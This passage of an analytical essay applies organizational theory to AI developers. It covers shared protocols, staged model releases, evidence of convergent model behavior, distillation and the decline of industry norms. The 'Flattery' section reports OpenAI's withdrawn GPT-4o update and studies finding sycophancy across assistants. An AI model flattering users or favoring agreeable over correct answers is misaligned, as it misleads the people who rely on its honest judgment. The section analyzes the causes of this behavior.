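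### The Model Context Protocol

Some shared practices spread for reasons that have little to do with legitimacy. An AI model that books meetings or searches a company's files has to exchange data with calendars, databases and other software. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common format for these connections, in November 2024. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google announced support in April. In December 2025, Anthropic handed the protocol to a foundation it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block.

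A common format reduces the number of connectors developers have to write. If ten AI applications each need to work with 100 tools, developers would need up to 1,000 separate connectors without a standard. With a standard, each application and each tool needs only one, or 110 in all. A new application that follows the standard can use all 100 tools immediately, while one with its own format needs 100 new connectors. The disadvantage of using a different format therefore grows as more tools adopt the standard.

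OpenAI could benefit from Anthropic's protocol without admiring Anthropic, just as hospitals can benefit from sharing a format for medical records. The protocol gave OpenAI's models access to tools that other people had already built. The timing fits this explanation, because Anthropic's largest rivals adopted the protocol after software companies had begun to build tools for it. But timing alone would not distinguish this explanation from copying for prestige, since OpenAI took three months to follow Anthropic's safety policy and four to adopt its protocol.

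The conditions that would make companies abandon the protocol are again more informative. A developer that adopted it for access to tools should switch if most tools moved to another format, even if Anthropic and OpenAI stayed with the old one.

Decoupling is also much harder with a technical standard. A company can publish a safety framework and neglect the tests, and outsiders may not notice for years, but the tools will not connect if it announces support for the protocol without implementing it.

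No developer seems to have failed because it lacked the protocol, and the largest developers adopted it too quickly to show what would have happened to one that held out. Selection did operate on the standards, however. OpenAI introduced its own plugin system for ChatGPT in 2023 and closed it in 2024, but the company survived and later adopted a competitor's format.

### Restricted and staged release

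Developers sometimes give a new model only to selected users or release it in steps. The practice is older than the frameworks. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in progressively larger versions over nine months because it was worried about misuse.

The most prominent recent case is Anthropic's Mythos, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic decided to offer it only to a limited set of vetted organizations. CSIS points out that no authority could have forced Anthropic to do this, and that another company might have chosen differently for commercial reasons.

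The White House reacted quickly and considered requiring a review before the most capable models were released, but in June it settled on a voluntary arrangement. The same month, the government used export controls to block people who were not American citizens from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. As with the frameworks, a company restricted itself before the state acted, but this time the state added its own restriction, based on nationality, instead of making the company's practice compulsory for everyone.

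OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on September 28, the day before the White House lunch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was "pacing our progress" and needed to be able to make confident claims about safety. OpenAI may have been imitating Anthropic, but a company that finds a problem in its own model has a reason to stop regardless of what its competitors are doing.

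On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported these to the American government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They are moving their own systems to newer standards without these weaknesses by the first half of 2027. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that neither company would publish its methods. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) noted that joint statements from the two companies are rare.

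The two rivals published on the same day by agreement, so the shared date does not show that one copied the other. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency, which is responsible for protecting the government's most sensitive networks, had publicly urged a faster switch to the new standards. The companies' findings were separate, but both faced the risk that publishing their methods would help attackers before anyone had time to replace the vulnerable systems. That risk would have been enough to make each company withhold the details independently. Coercive pressure is also possible, because their close consultation with the government could have had the same effect.

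Professional norms probably mattered too. Security researchers commonly report a flaw to whoever can fix it before telling the public. The joint statement describes testing systems by trying to break them as best practice in cryptography. People with this training would probably handle a dangerous finding similarly at either company.

In July 2026, Anthropic used Mythos to find two other cryptographic attacks, which Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes in some detail. One weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked only against a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use. Anthropic published those attacks but withheld the more dangerous ones in December, so its practice changed with the size of the danger. We would expect this from a company that was responding to the problem, although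 the government was also much more involved in December.

No developer appears to have failed because it released its models too freely. Companies that publish their models' weights cannot restrict them afterward, and several, including DeepSeek and Mistral, are still in business. A company that restricts its models is more likely to hurt itself in the short run, because a less cautious rival could serve the customers it gives up.

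Two American companies that work closely with the same government are also a small sample. The joint statement warns that "American labs are not the only research labs." If a developer in another country found the same weaknesses and kept its methods private, independent problem-solving or professional norms would explain the similarity better than pressure from Washington.

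## Similar behavior across AI models

Researchers have to test AI models directly to find out how similar they are. Two developers can handle a dangerous finding in the same way and still sell models that behave differently, and models from very different companies can give nearly the same answers. Most researchers have either asked models questions that have many good answers or checked whether models make the same mistakes.

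### Questions with many good answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested more than 70 language models and described 25 of them in detail. They took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and had each model answer each request 50 times. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The similarity score for two embeddings is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. Different models' answers to the same request had average scores between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.81, both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our" to advertise a phone case.

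These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar the answers would have been anyway. As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to different requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. But two people who write metaphors about time will use some of the same words even if their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them passed 0.8, the level the original study treated as convergence. Ordinary pairs of answers to the same request passed 0.8 two or three times as often, so some convergence remains after allowing for the shared topic. However, both answers in each ordinary pair came from the same model, so they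 are weaker evidence that different models are alike.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) measured similarity across AI models by asking for single words and counting exact matches. Parikh sent 96 requests, such as "Name a tree," to 105 models from more than twenty developers. Each model received each request eight times. Oak made up 95% of the trees named, hammer 95% of the tools and rose 92% of the flowers. When Parikh asked for any word at all, 46% of the answers were "serendipity."

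People's answers vary more than the models' do. Parikh compared the models with surveys in which American students listed members of a category, counting only the first item on each student's list. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of 20 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students', and only 31% of the students listed oak first. The clearest exception was countries, because two thirds of the students named their own. The comparison is rough, since the students were making lists and were all surveyed in one country around 2004, but the answers of a more diverse group would probably have varied more.

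Models are less alike in how they write than in what they say. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 25 measures of content and style. On each measure, a score of 1 means that two models' answers are as alike as two answers from the same model, and 0 means that they are no more alike than answers picked at random. General meaning scored 0.91, overlap in wording scored 0.34 or 0.51 depending on the measure, and the way answers end scored 0.10.

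Whether models are becoming more alike also depends on the feature measured. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. It measured the distance between answers as 1 minus their similarity. On a test that asks for unusual uses of common objects, the average distance between different providers' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32.

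Qiu and colleagues followed five families of open-weight models from 2024 to 2026 and also found that the general meaning of answers had converged. But the models grew less alike on 14 of the 21 measures that clearly changed, including a sentence-by-sentence comparison of content. Each model's own answers also became more repetitive on most measures. Asking one model for ten ideas may therefore produce less variety than in 2024, while asking ten models may produce more, at least in wording and detail. Most of the models were small, so the largest ones may have changed differently.

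### Shared mistakes

Shared mistakes are useful evidence of similarity because two good models will agree on most correct answers even if they have nothing else in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. On a second set of questions, answered by 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

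Some of this agreement could come from the questions. Suppose two accurate models are marked wrong on the same 50 questions, but the official answer is wrong for 20 of them. If both models give the correct answer to those 20 and agree by chance on a third of the other 30, they will agree 60% of the time, even though they share no more real mistakes than chance would produce. Both people and models are also more likely to choose some wrong answers than others.

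Shared errors matter most when several models make the same kind of decision. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the quarter of applicants that a model rates highest. If 20 employers judged independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. The same people can therefore be rejected everywhere even if employers buy from different developers. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, in which case even perfect judges would have agreed to reject them.

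Tests from 2026 also found that different models' errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine models acting as judges. That makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, using the formula *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) for *k* judges with an average error correlation of ρ. All nine were wrong together on about 5% of the items, which should almost never happen if their errors were independent. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters.

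Sharing a developer does not seem to make leading models' errors much more similar. In one test in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different providers and at 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. This suggests that models of similar ability tend to make similar mistakes, although the experiment could not identify the cause.

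Models can share many errors without all failing on the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that at least one of 52 models correctly answered each of 130 graduate-level science questions, although about 5% of the problems on a mathematics test were solved by none of the models. The average correlation between pairs of models does not show how often all of them fail at once, so a developer that wants a backup for its own model would have to measure simultaneous failures directly.

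### Differences in character

Models disagree more when they have to choose between two good principles. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 requests that force such a choice. In one, a user wants an exciting story, with no moral lesson, about two 14-year-old shoplifters. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request, and Claude 4 Opus scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favored each principle. At least two models clearly disagreed on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000.

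The differences partly followed the developer. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Gemini emphasized emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok favored efficiency. The researchers designed the requests to provoke disagreement, so the totals do not show how often models disagree in ordinary use. Claude 4 Opus scored the twelve models, including itself. Even so, the test found differences between developers that a simple request, such as naming a tree, would not reveal.

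A model specification is a document in which a developer describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's was the only detailed public one when Zhang and colleagues tested five OpenAI models. OpenAI trains its models to follow the specification, but the five often disagreed with one another. All five broke it on 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least.

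Part of the reason is that the specification's principles can conflict. Models are supposed to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid helping with harm, but a researcher's question about a dangerous subject can make it impossible to do both. The specification can also be too loose to produce similar answers. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon, every OpenAI model refused, but only some suggested legal ways to stay safe. The judges found that all the answers complied with the specification.

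### Common data and training methods

The null explanation for similar models is that developers use much the same public text and methods. They first pretrain a model to predict an enormous amount of text. The resulting base model can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and finally train it by rewarding answers that score well.

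Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tried to find out which stage of training makes models' answers alike. They fine-tuned a base model from Meta on about 950 ordinary examples and 30 metaphors, none of which were about the five topics they planned to test. When they asked the model for metaphors about those topics, it tended to use one particular image for each of four topics, such as a river for time. Since the examples had not taught it these images, the tendencies probably came from pretraining.

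The researchers then added one metaphor for each topic to the examples. When the metaphor used the image that the model was already most likely to use, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the answers. When the metaphor compared time to a sandwich, rivers remained more common in the answers. The sandwich became common only after the examples included five to seven copies of that metaphor. Fine-tuning can therefore introduce a new answer, but it strengthens an existing one much more easily. Meta's pretraining text may have included some writing by earlier AI models, so this experiment does not completely rule out copying between developers.

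Parikh found similar evidence in other open models. The base models already ranked the 105 models' favorite answer above their other most common answers in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Word frequency alone does not explain this. Potato is a more common English word than carrot, but only four of 828 vegetable answers were "potato".

"Serendipity" fits this pattern less well. The base version of one open model never gave the word in 199 attempts, but the version fine-tuned on examples gave it 14% of the time. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million examples, but some of them contain a simulated tool for picking random words, which returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. The model may have learned to give the word from these examples, although Parikh's evidence is only correlational.

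Later training can also make a model less like the others. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 models share the same original pretraining, but V3.2 was one of the three most unusual models in Parikh's census, while V3-0324 was fairly conventional. Their favorite answers differed in 40 of 96 categories. Shared pretraining text makes similar answers likely, but a developer can still change them a great deal.

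### Training on another developer's outputs

A developer can also copy a competitor's model by training its own on that model's answers, a method called distillation. Developers often use it legitimately on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and also found Chinese organizations training on American models' outputs (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called distillation a common practice that American companies use too (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

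Distillation is a more literal kind of copying than DiMaggio and Powell described. A hospital that imitates another usually copies its visible structure and has to work out the daily routines for itself. A developer that trains a model on Claude's answers copies behavior directly, perhaps including habits that nobody at either company has noticed. Developers can also copy behavior by accident, when they collect web pages that a competitor's model wrote.

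The best evidence of copying would be shared quirks, just as an unusual cutoff in two hospitals' infection manuals would suggest a common source. Two models that give the same rare answers in many categories are probably related, whereas a shared common answer such as "oak" is almost no evidence. Parikh compared all 5,460 pairs of models and found none that were unusually similar, after allowing for how often each model avoids common answers and how rare its other answers tend to be. The test could easily have missed real copying because each pair has few rare answers to compare. Pooling the pairs did reveal similarity within families. The most similar model was from the same family for 56 of 93 models, compared with about 43 expected from the models' general tendencies alone.

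Kim and colleagues found that an older Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. One company may have copied the other's model, or the models may share a component that the companies have not disclosed.

Recent limits on distillation may provide a better test. According to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their defenses against distillation, which is delaying some Chinese models. If distillation was making those models resemble Claude and GPT, their next versions should have fewer of the American models' quirks. The United States has also restricted Chinese developers' access to overseas data centers, which could change their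 models for other reasons. Comparing developers that relied heavily on distillation with developers that lost as much computing power but had not relied on it would help separate the two effects.

### Choosing which model to release

Developers train several candidates and release the ones that do best with users or on standard tests of ability (benchmarks). This selection among models can make them more alike even if every developer survives and none copies another. In Price's formula, selection depends on whether a candidate's features affect its chance of release.

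Suppose each developer trains four candidate models, whose scores on some feature follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Users like that feature, so each developer releases its highest-scoring candidate. The released models will average about 60, with a standard deviation of about 7. With 27 candidates per developer, the average will be about 70 and the standard deviation about 5.

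In 2025, Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. If developers all choose their models by such votes, their models should come to share the traits that voters like. But if one developer chooses its models to suit business customers and another to suit social media users, selection could make their models less alike.

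The scores that developers use in training can have a similar effect. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers. People often liked several answers about equally, but reward models, which score answers in place of people during training, were less reliable in these cases and tended to score one answer higher. A developer that trains on these scores will push its model toward that answer. This will make different developers' models more alike only if their reward models give high scores to similar answers.

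Using one AI model to grade another links their behavior more directly. When Kim and colleagues did this, the grader overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Developers who used the same grader to choose among candidate models would favor those that share its mistakes.

### Staff, specifications and law

Published specifications are easy to copy. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), the constitution that Anthropic used for Claude in 2023 included most of the rules that DeepMind had written for its chatbot Sparrow, leaving out only those that limited humanlike behavior and advice on sensitive subjects. Anthropic described the rules it kept as a state-of-the-art solution to possible harms, so it seems to have been copying a respected competitor's answer to an uncertain problem. Even so, Claude and Google's Gemini had different priorities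 when Zhang and colleagues tested them two years later.

Staff who move between developers can bring unwritten ideas about how a model should behave. John Schulman, for example, has worked at three developers and co-wrote the study by Zhang and colleagues. If such moves affect how models behave, a developer that hires a competitor's specialists in model behavior should release models that behave more like that competitor's in the areas where those people worked.

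Law can't explain why AI models name the same tree when asked to name one, because the American and European rules for frontier models let developers decide how a model should answer ordinary questions. China's 2023 rules on generative AI do require content to reflect "core socialist values," which should make Chinese models more like each other and less like American ones on political questions.

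### Telling the causes apart

Each cause predicts that different models will be alike, or that they will be alike on different subjects.

| Cause | Which models should be alike | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Common data and methods | Those trained on similar text in similar ways, whoever made them | Models with little training text in common are just as alike |
| Distillation | A model and those trained on its outputs, especially in their quirks | Similarity stays the same after the source developer cuts off access |
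| Choice among candidates | Those that developers chose by the same ratings or benchmarks | Rejected candidates are as alike as released ones |
| Shared staff or specifications | Those from developers that hired the same people or used the same rules | Models are just as alike on subjects that the staff or rules did not cover |
| Law | Those sold under the same rules, on the subjects that the rules cover | The same model behaves no differently where the rules do not apply |

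So far, the developer explains only a small part of the similarity. In Kim and colleagues' data, having the same developer raised agreement on errors by two to seven percentage points. Accuracy had a larger effect on the 71-model test, where raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation added more than five points. This fits shared data and methods, but it also fits selection by benchmarks, since developers would be choosing models that can answer the same questions.

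Evidence on whether newer models are more alike is mixed. Patel and colleagues found that newer models' answers were closer in meaning, but acknowledged that distillation, shared training text or common methods could be responsible. Parikh found no clear trend overall after separating small models from large ones. Most of the major developers' models became more conventional over time, while some of the newest Claude models became less so. Even a clear trend would not identify the cause, because developers have more competitors' outputs to train on and more benchmarks to optimize for each year.

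The most useful missing evidence is about the effect of training text. Researchers could train one group of models on the same text with different methods, and another on different text with the same method. If the models in the first group turned out more alike than those in the second, the text would be the more important cause. This would be very expensive with the largest models, but researchers could reasonably start with small ones, since the oak effect does not require a large model.

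### Flattery

Flattery is a hard case because several of these causes could produce it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes had together weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. It had also tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

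User approval could therefore favor flattery at two stages, since it shaped the model during training and helped the finished model pass the test for release. Public criticism then pushed against flattery. The ratings and the complaints may both have been sincere, because compliments that are pleasant at first become irritating when repeated, and a thumbs-up records only the reaction to one answer.

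In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found flattery in five assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They also found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched their own views, and sometimes preferred a convincing, flattering answer to a correct one. Any developer that trains on such preferences could produce a flattering model without looking at its competitors. The null explanation is therefore the best starting point for explaining why several assistants flatter, though not how much each of them does.

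Comparing released models with the candidates that developers rejected would help show how much selection added to flattery. If training alone is responsible, both groups should be about equally flattering, but the released models should be more flattering if the choice of candidate matters too. Developers have this evidence, but outsiders rarely see it. If flattery spreads through distillation, a model trained on a flattering model's answers should flatter in the same phrases, even if its developer never used human ratings.

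Other developers' reactions to OpenAI's withdrawal are also useful evidence. If they reduced flattery soon afterward, before their own users complained, they were probably responding to OpenAI's experience or to a new professional norm. If each waited for complaints about its own model, independent problem-solving would be enough to explain the change. In either case, flattery could return whenever a developer gives more weight to user ratings, unless the developer tests for flattery separately.

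### Models are not organizations

Theories about organizations apply only partly to AI models, because models do not decide how to change. Managers may copy a competitor to look legitimate, but a model may answer "oak" when asked to name a tree without any manager having decided that it should. Institutional pressure can affect models through their developers, so a researcher needs evidence that the pressure influenced developers and that they changed their models as a result.

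AI models have a rough equivalent of structural inertia. In the experiment by Fortier and colleagues, the preferences from pretraining persisted despite small changes to the examples, much as an organization's core features persist despite reform. But DeepSeek changed many of its model's favorite answers without pretraining it again. Developers also don't have to persuade the model, whereas a hospital director who reorganizes a ward has to deal with its staff.

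Selection also works differently for AI models. A hospital that closes has usually failed at something, but developers routinely retire successful models to make room for better ones. Counting retired models would therefore show very little about which features put users off or lower benchmark scores. Inheritance is much closer to biology for models than for organizations, because a developer can copy a model exactly and train the copy further, while a new hospital's founders can only imitate an old one.

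OpenAI's models can break the rules in their specification because the rules conflict or because training is imprecise, even if everyone at the company wants them to comply. Calling a violation decoupling would require evidence that the company published the rules for the sake of appearances and avoided checking whether its models followed them.

Models from one developer are also not independent cases. Sixteen of the 105 models in Parikh's census belong to OpenAI's GPT family, and one decision at OpenAI could affect many of them. Parikh checked for this by comparing each model with a sample containing one model from each family, and the most and least conventional models stayed the same. A researcher who wants to explain similarity by pressures on developers has only about twenty developers to study.

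## How organizational norms last or collapse

The pressure that led organizations to adopt a practice also affects how long they keep it. This matters most for costly norms, such as testing a product for longer than customers demand, because any organization could save money by dropping them.

### What each mechanism predicts

A norm that organizations follow under coercive pressure should last as long as the enforcement or dependence behind it. Suppose a safety test costs a factory $1 million a year, and inspectors catch a fifth of the factories that skip it. Skipping the test is unprofitable only if the fine is more than $5 million. If budget cuts halve the number of inspections, that threshold rises to $10 million, so the norm can collapse even if the rule and the fine stay the same.

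A copied norm should last while the organizations that others copy keep it and seem successful. It can also collapse the way it spread, one organization at a time. In the earlier example of ten hospitals, a patient-safety department cost 10 units a year, and each hospital with one gained 1.5 units for every other hospital that had one. If the cost rose to 14, all ten would keep their departments, because even the hospital with the least to gain would get 14.5. At 15, that hospital would close its department. The next hospital's benefit would then fall from 15.5 to 14, so it would close its department too, and eventually none would be left. Cutting the cost to 12 would not bring them back, because the first hospital to reopen its department would get only 11. Yet all ten would have kept their departments if the cost had never risen above 12.

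A professional norm should last as long as the people who hold it influence hiring and decisions. Greenwood, Suddaby and Hinings (2002), in *Theorizing Change*, note that people feel uncomfortable when they depart from shared prescriptions and try to justify themselves, so such a norm may need little enforcement. But specialists can lose their influence even if they keep their standards. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter in the report of the American commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how the contractor Halliburton prepared cement that had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests. Managers onshore let the crew use it anyway, apparently without checking that it was stable.

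A practice that spread through competitive selection should last as long as the environment rewards it. If nobody rewards a costly precaution, the firms that take it should fail more often or attract fewer founders. But if the difference in failure rates is small, selection can take decades to remove the precaution, and managers might drop it long before then.

Precautions against rare accidents are especially vulnerable. Suppose a precaution cuts a firm's yearly risk of a ruinous accident from 1% to 0.2%, but its cost raises the risk of ordinary failure from 4% to 5%. Firms that take it fail at about 5.2% a year and firms that don't at about 5%, so selection works against the precaution even though it prevents four fifths of the accidents. There is also a 37% chance that ten firms without the precaution will all go ten years without an accident, which will make it look like a waste of money.

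### Political, functional and social causes

Norms usually have several supports and can lose them one at a time. In *The Antecedents of Deinstitutionalization* (1992), Christine Oliver argued against the assumption that established practices simply persist, and divided the causes of their abandonment into political, functional and social ones. Suppose a hospital stops requiring a second check before operations. The cause is political if the surgeons who defended the check have lost power, functional if new equipment makes the check seem pointless, and social if so many staff have left that few still believe a good hospital does it.

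Aksom (2021), in *Deinstitutionalization revisited*, objects that organizations can't abandon a practice in this way if they fully take it for granted, because they never evaluate it. On this view, Oliver's account covers only practices that are popular but still open to question. But Aksom also proposes to judge whether a practice is fully institutionalized by whether organizations can abandon it. Any practice that collapsed would then turn out not to have been fully institutionalized, so no evidence could count against the claim.

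A norm is more likely to last when nobody thinks to calculate its cost. I doubt that many expensive precautions reach this stage, since someone has to approve their budget every year.

### Permanent employment in Japan

Large Japanese companies customarily kept their regular employees from graduation until retirement at about 55. They began this in the early 1920s, when workers were scarce, and the practice became more established after the Second World War, when employers offered stable jobs in return for labor peace. Companies and the state then presented it as part of traditional Japanese culture, although factory workers had changed jobs frequently at the start of the century.

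During the slump of the 1990s, many Japanese managers decided that they had too many employees. *Downsizing and the Deinstitutionalization of Permanent Employment in Japan* (Ahmadjian and Robinson, 2001) followed 1,638 listed companies from 1990 to 1997. The share that cut their workforce by at least 5% in a year rose from 3.8% in 1991 to 24% in 1996, then fell slightly to 22.2% in 1997. By then, more than half of the companies had made such a cut at least once. Only 32 companies were excluded because they had left the stock exchange, nearly all through mergers or delisting rather than bankruptcy, so the change happened within existing companies, not through selection among them.

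Companies were more likely to cut jobs when they had low profits and weak sales growth, which are functional causes in Oliver's terms. But financial trouble was only part of the explanation. Companies held out longer if they were large, were old, paid well or were popular with graduates, while those with more foreign shareholders cut jobs sooner. Ahmadjian (2005) later found that foreign investors had influence mainly in companies with weaker ties to domestic banks and corporate groups. This fits the idea that a norm lasts while companies depend on people who support it.

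Ahmadjian and Robinson explain the spread of job cuts by "safety in numbers." In 1993, the electronics company Pioneer told 35 senior employees to choose between retirement and dismissal. Newspapers treated this as a sign that permanent employment was ending, and Pioneer withdrew the plan within weeks. A few years later, similar announcements attracted little attention. Ahmadjian and Robinson also found that older companies were less likely to cut jobs, but that this difference shrank as cuts became common. They estimate that it would disappear once about 19% of companies a year had made cuts over the previous three years, close to the highest level in the data.

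Less prominent companies abandoned the norm first, and each one that did made it a little less embarrassing for others to follow. The most respected companies were generally the last to give it up, so the norm did not collapse because other companies were copying them.

Ahmadjian and Robinson allowed for the possibility that large companies had more money and could survive more bad years before cutting jobs, and still found that these companies responded more strongly to cuts elsewhere. Job cuts also remained closely tied to poor performance, whereas healthy companies should have started making them too if cuts had become fashionable. Some other change during the 1990s that made all companies more willing to cut jobs is harder to rule out, although the study controlled for economic growth and the passage of time.

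Whether the norm collapsed is also debatable. *Race to the Bottom*, an article on Japanese multinationals, argues that lifetime employment is still intact, and notes that it covered only about 30% to 35% of workers in the 1980s. Ahmadjian and Robinson counted every 5% reduction in staff, whether by layoffs, early retirement, transfers to affiliates or hiring fewer graduates. A company could therefore shrink while keeping its promise to most existing employees. There is stronger evidence that companies became less afraid to shrink than that they stopped offering long careers.

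### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care program is a better test of a norm that had almost no penalties from the start. The Chemical Manufacturers Association created it in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. According to Jennifer Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries the public considers untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe.

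Every member of the association had to adopt the program's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. But one of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The codes set no targets for reducing pollution, companies assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, reasoned that such a program could still work through all three institutional pressures. Executives could shame laggards at meetings, the codes could spread new values, and companies could copy one another's methods. If so, members should have reduced their emissions faster than nonmembers. King and Lenox tested this with data on 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with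 the level expected for its size and line of business.

Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, and members did not improve faster. In one analysis they improved more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. That stricter test relies on companies that joined or left after 1990. Membership grew only from 130 to 160, so the test could easily have missed a real effect in either direction.

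The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among nonmembers but by less than 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with nonmembers understates the program's effect on the whole industry, although the program would have achieved that effect by protecting its members from scrutiny.

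The results look like decoupling, but members may instead have reported their emissions more carefully or made the easy reductions earlier. Because King and Lenox measured emissions rather than compliance with the codes, they also can't rule out that some members did everything the codes required without reducing their emissions much.

The industry mainly replied that the program had changed. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), its representative said that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security program now included third-party verification. These changes do not contradict findings about the years before 1997, and they suggest that the industry had come to agree that self-assessment was not enough. King later wrote that a federal report had credited the research with directly helping to improve the program.

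*Changing Business as Usual* gives a more favorable account of Responsible Care, citing research that attributes the program's success to executives from leading companies pressing their peers to comply. Such pressure may well have existed, but King and Lenox's results suggest that in the early years it was too weak to make members cut emissions faster than other companies.

### Inspections at American nuclear plants

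The American nuclear industry also acted after an accident damaged every company's reputation. In December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the utilities that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect those plants. According to a description of INPO published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the industry's government regulator, the utilities supported INPO because they recognized that one company's actions affect all the others.

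At the time of the Deepwater Horizon report, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A typical team of about 20 people, a third of them permanent inspectors and the rest on loan from the industry, spent two weeks at the site. INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president revealed every grade to the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room. Executives whose plants received a 4 had to explain themselves on the spot, and a 5 meant a shutdown.

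Plants had a financial reason to do well in these inspections, as well as a wish to avoid embarrassment. The industry's mutual insurance company charged lower premiums for plants with better grades, and it required its customers to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight. No utility had ever left INPO. The insurance discount matters because it rewards precautions every year, including the many years without an accident, when selection would otherwise work against them.

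INPO could also turn to the regulator. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees had been sleeping on the job. Letters and further inspections did not fix the problems. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down, and when the company proposed a plan for reopening, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan. Several top executives lost their jobs. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO in its first 15 years also persuaded some companies to close plants temporarily or delay opening them. The threat of an order from the regulator may have helped persuade them.

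According to slides published by CSIS, some member companies challenged INPO's authority in its first five years despite this support, and the industry responded by giving INPO more authority.

The evidence that INPO made plants safer is weaker than the evidence that companies took it seriously. Emergency shutdowns became much less common over the following three decades, but regulation, training and control rooms also changed, and there was no comparable group of American plants outside INPO. This record cannot show how much of the improvement was due to peers, insurers or the regulator.

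### When self-regulation works

The three cases differ in who could punish a company and how much they could find out about it.

| | Permanent employment | Early Responsible Care | Nuclear inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
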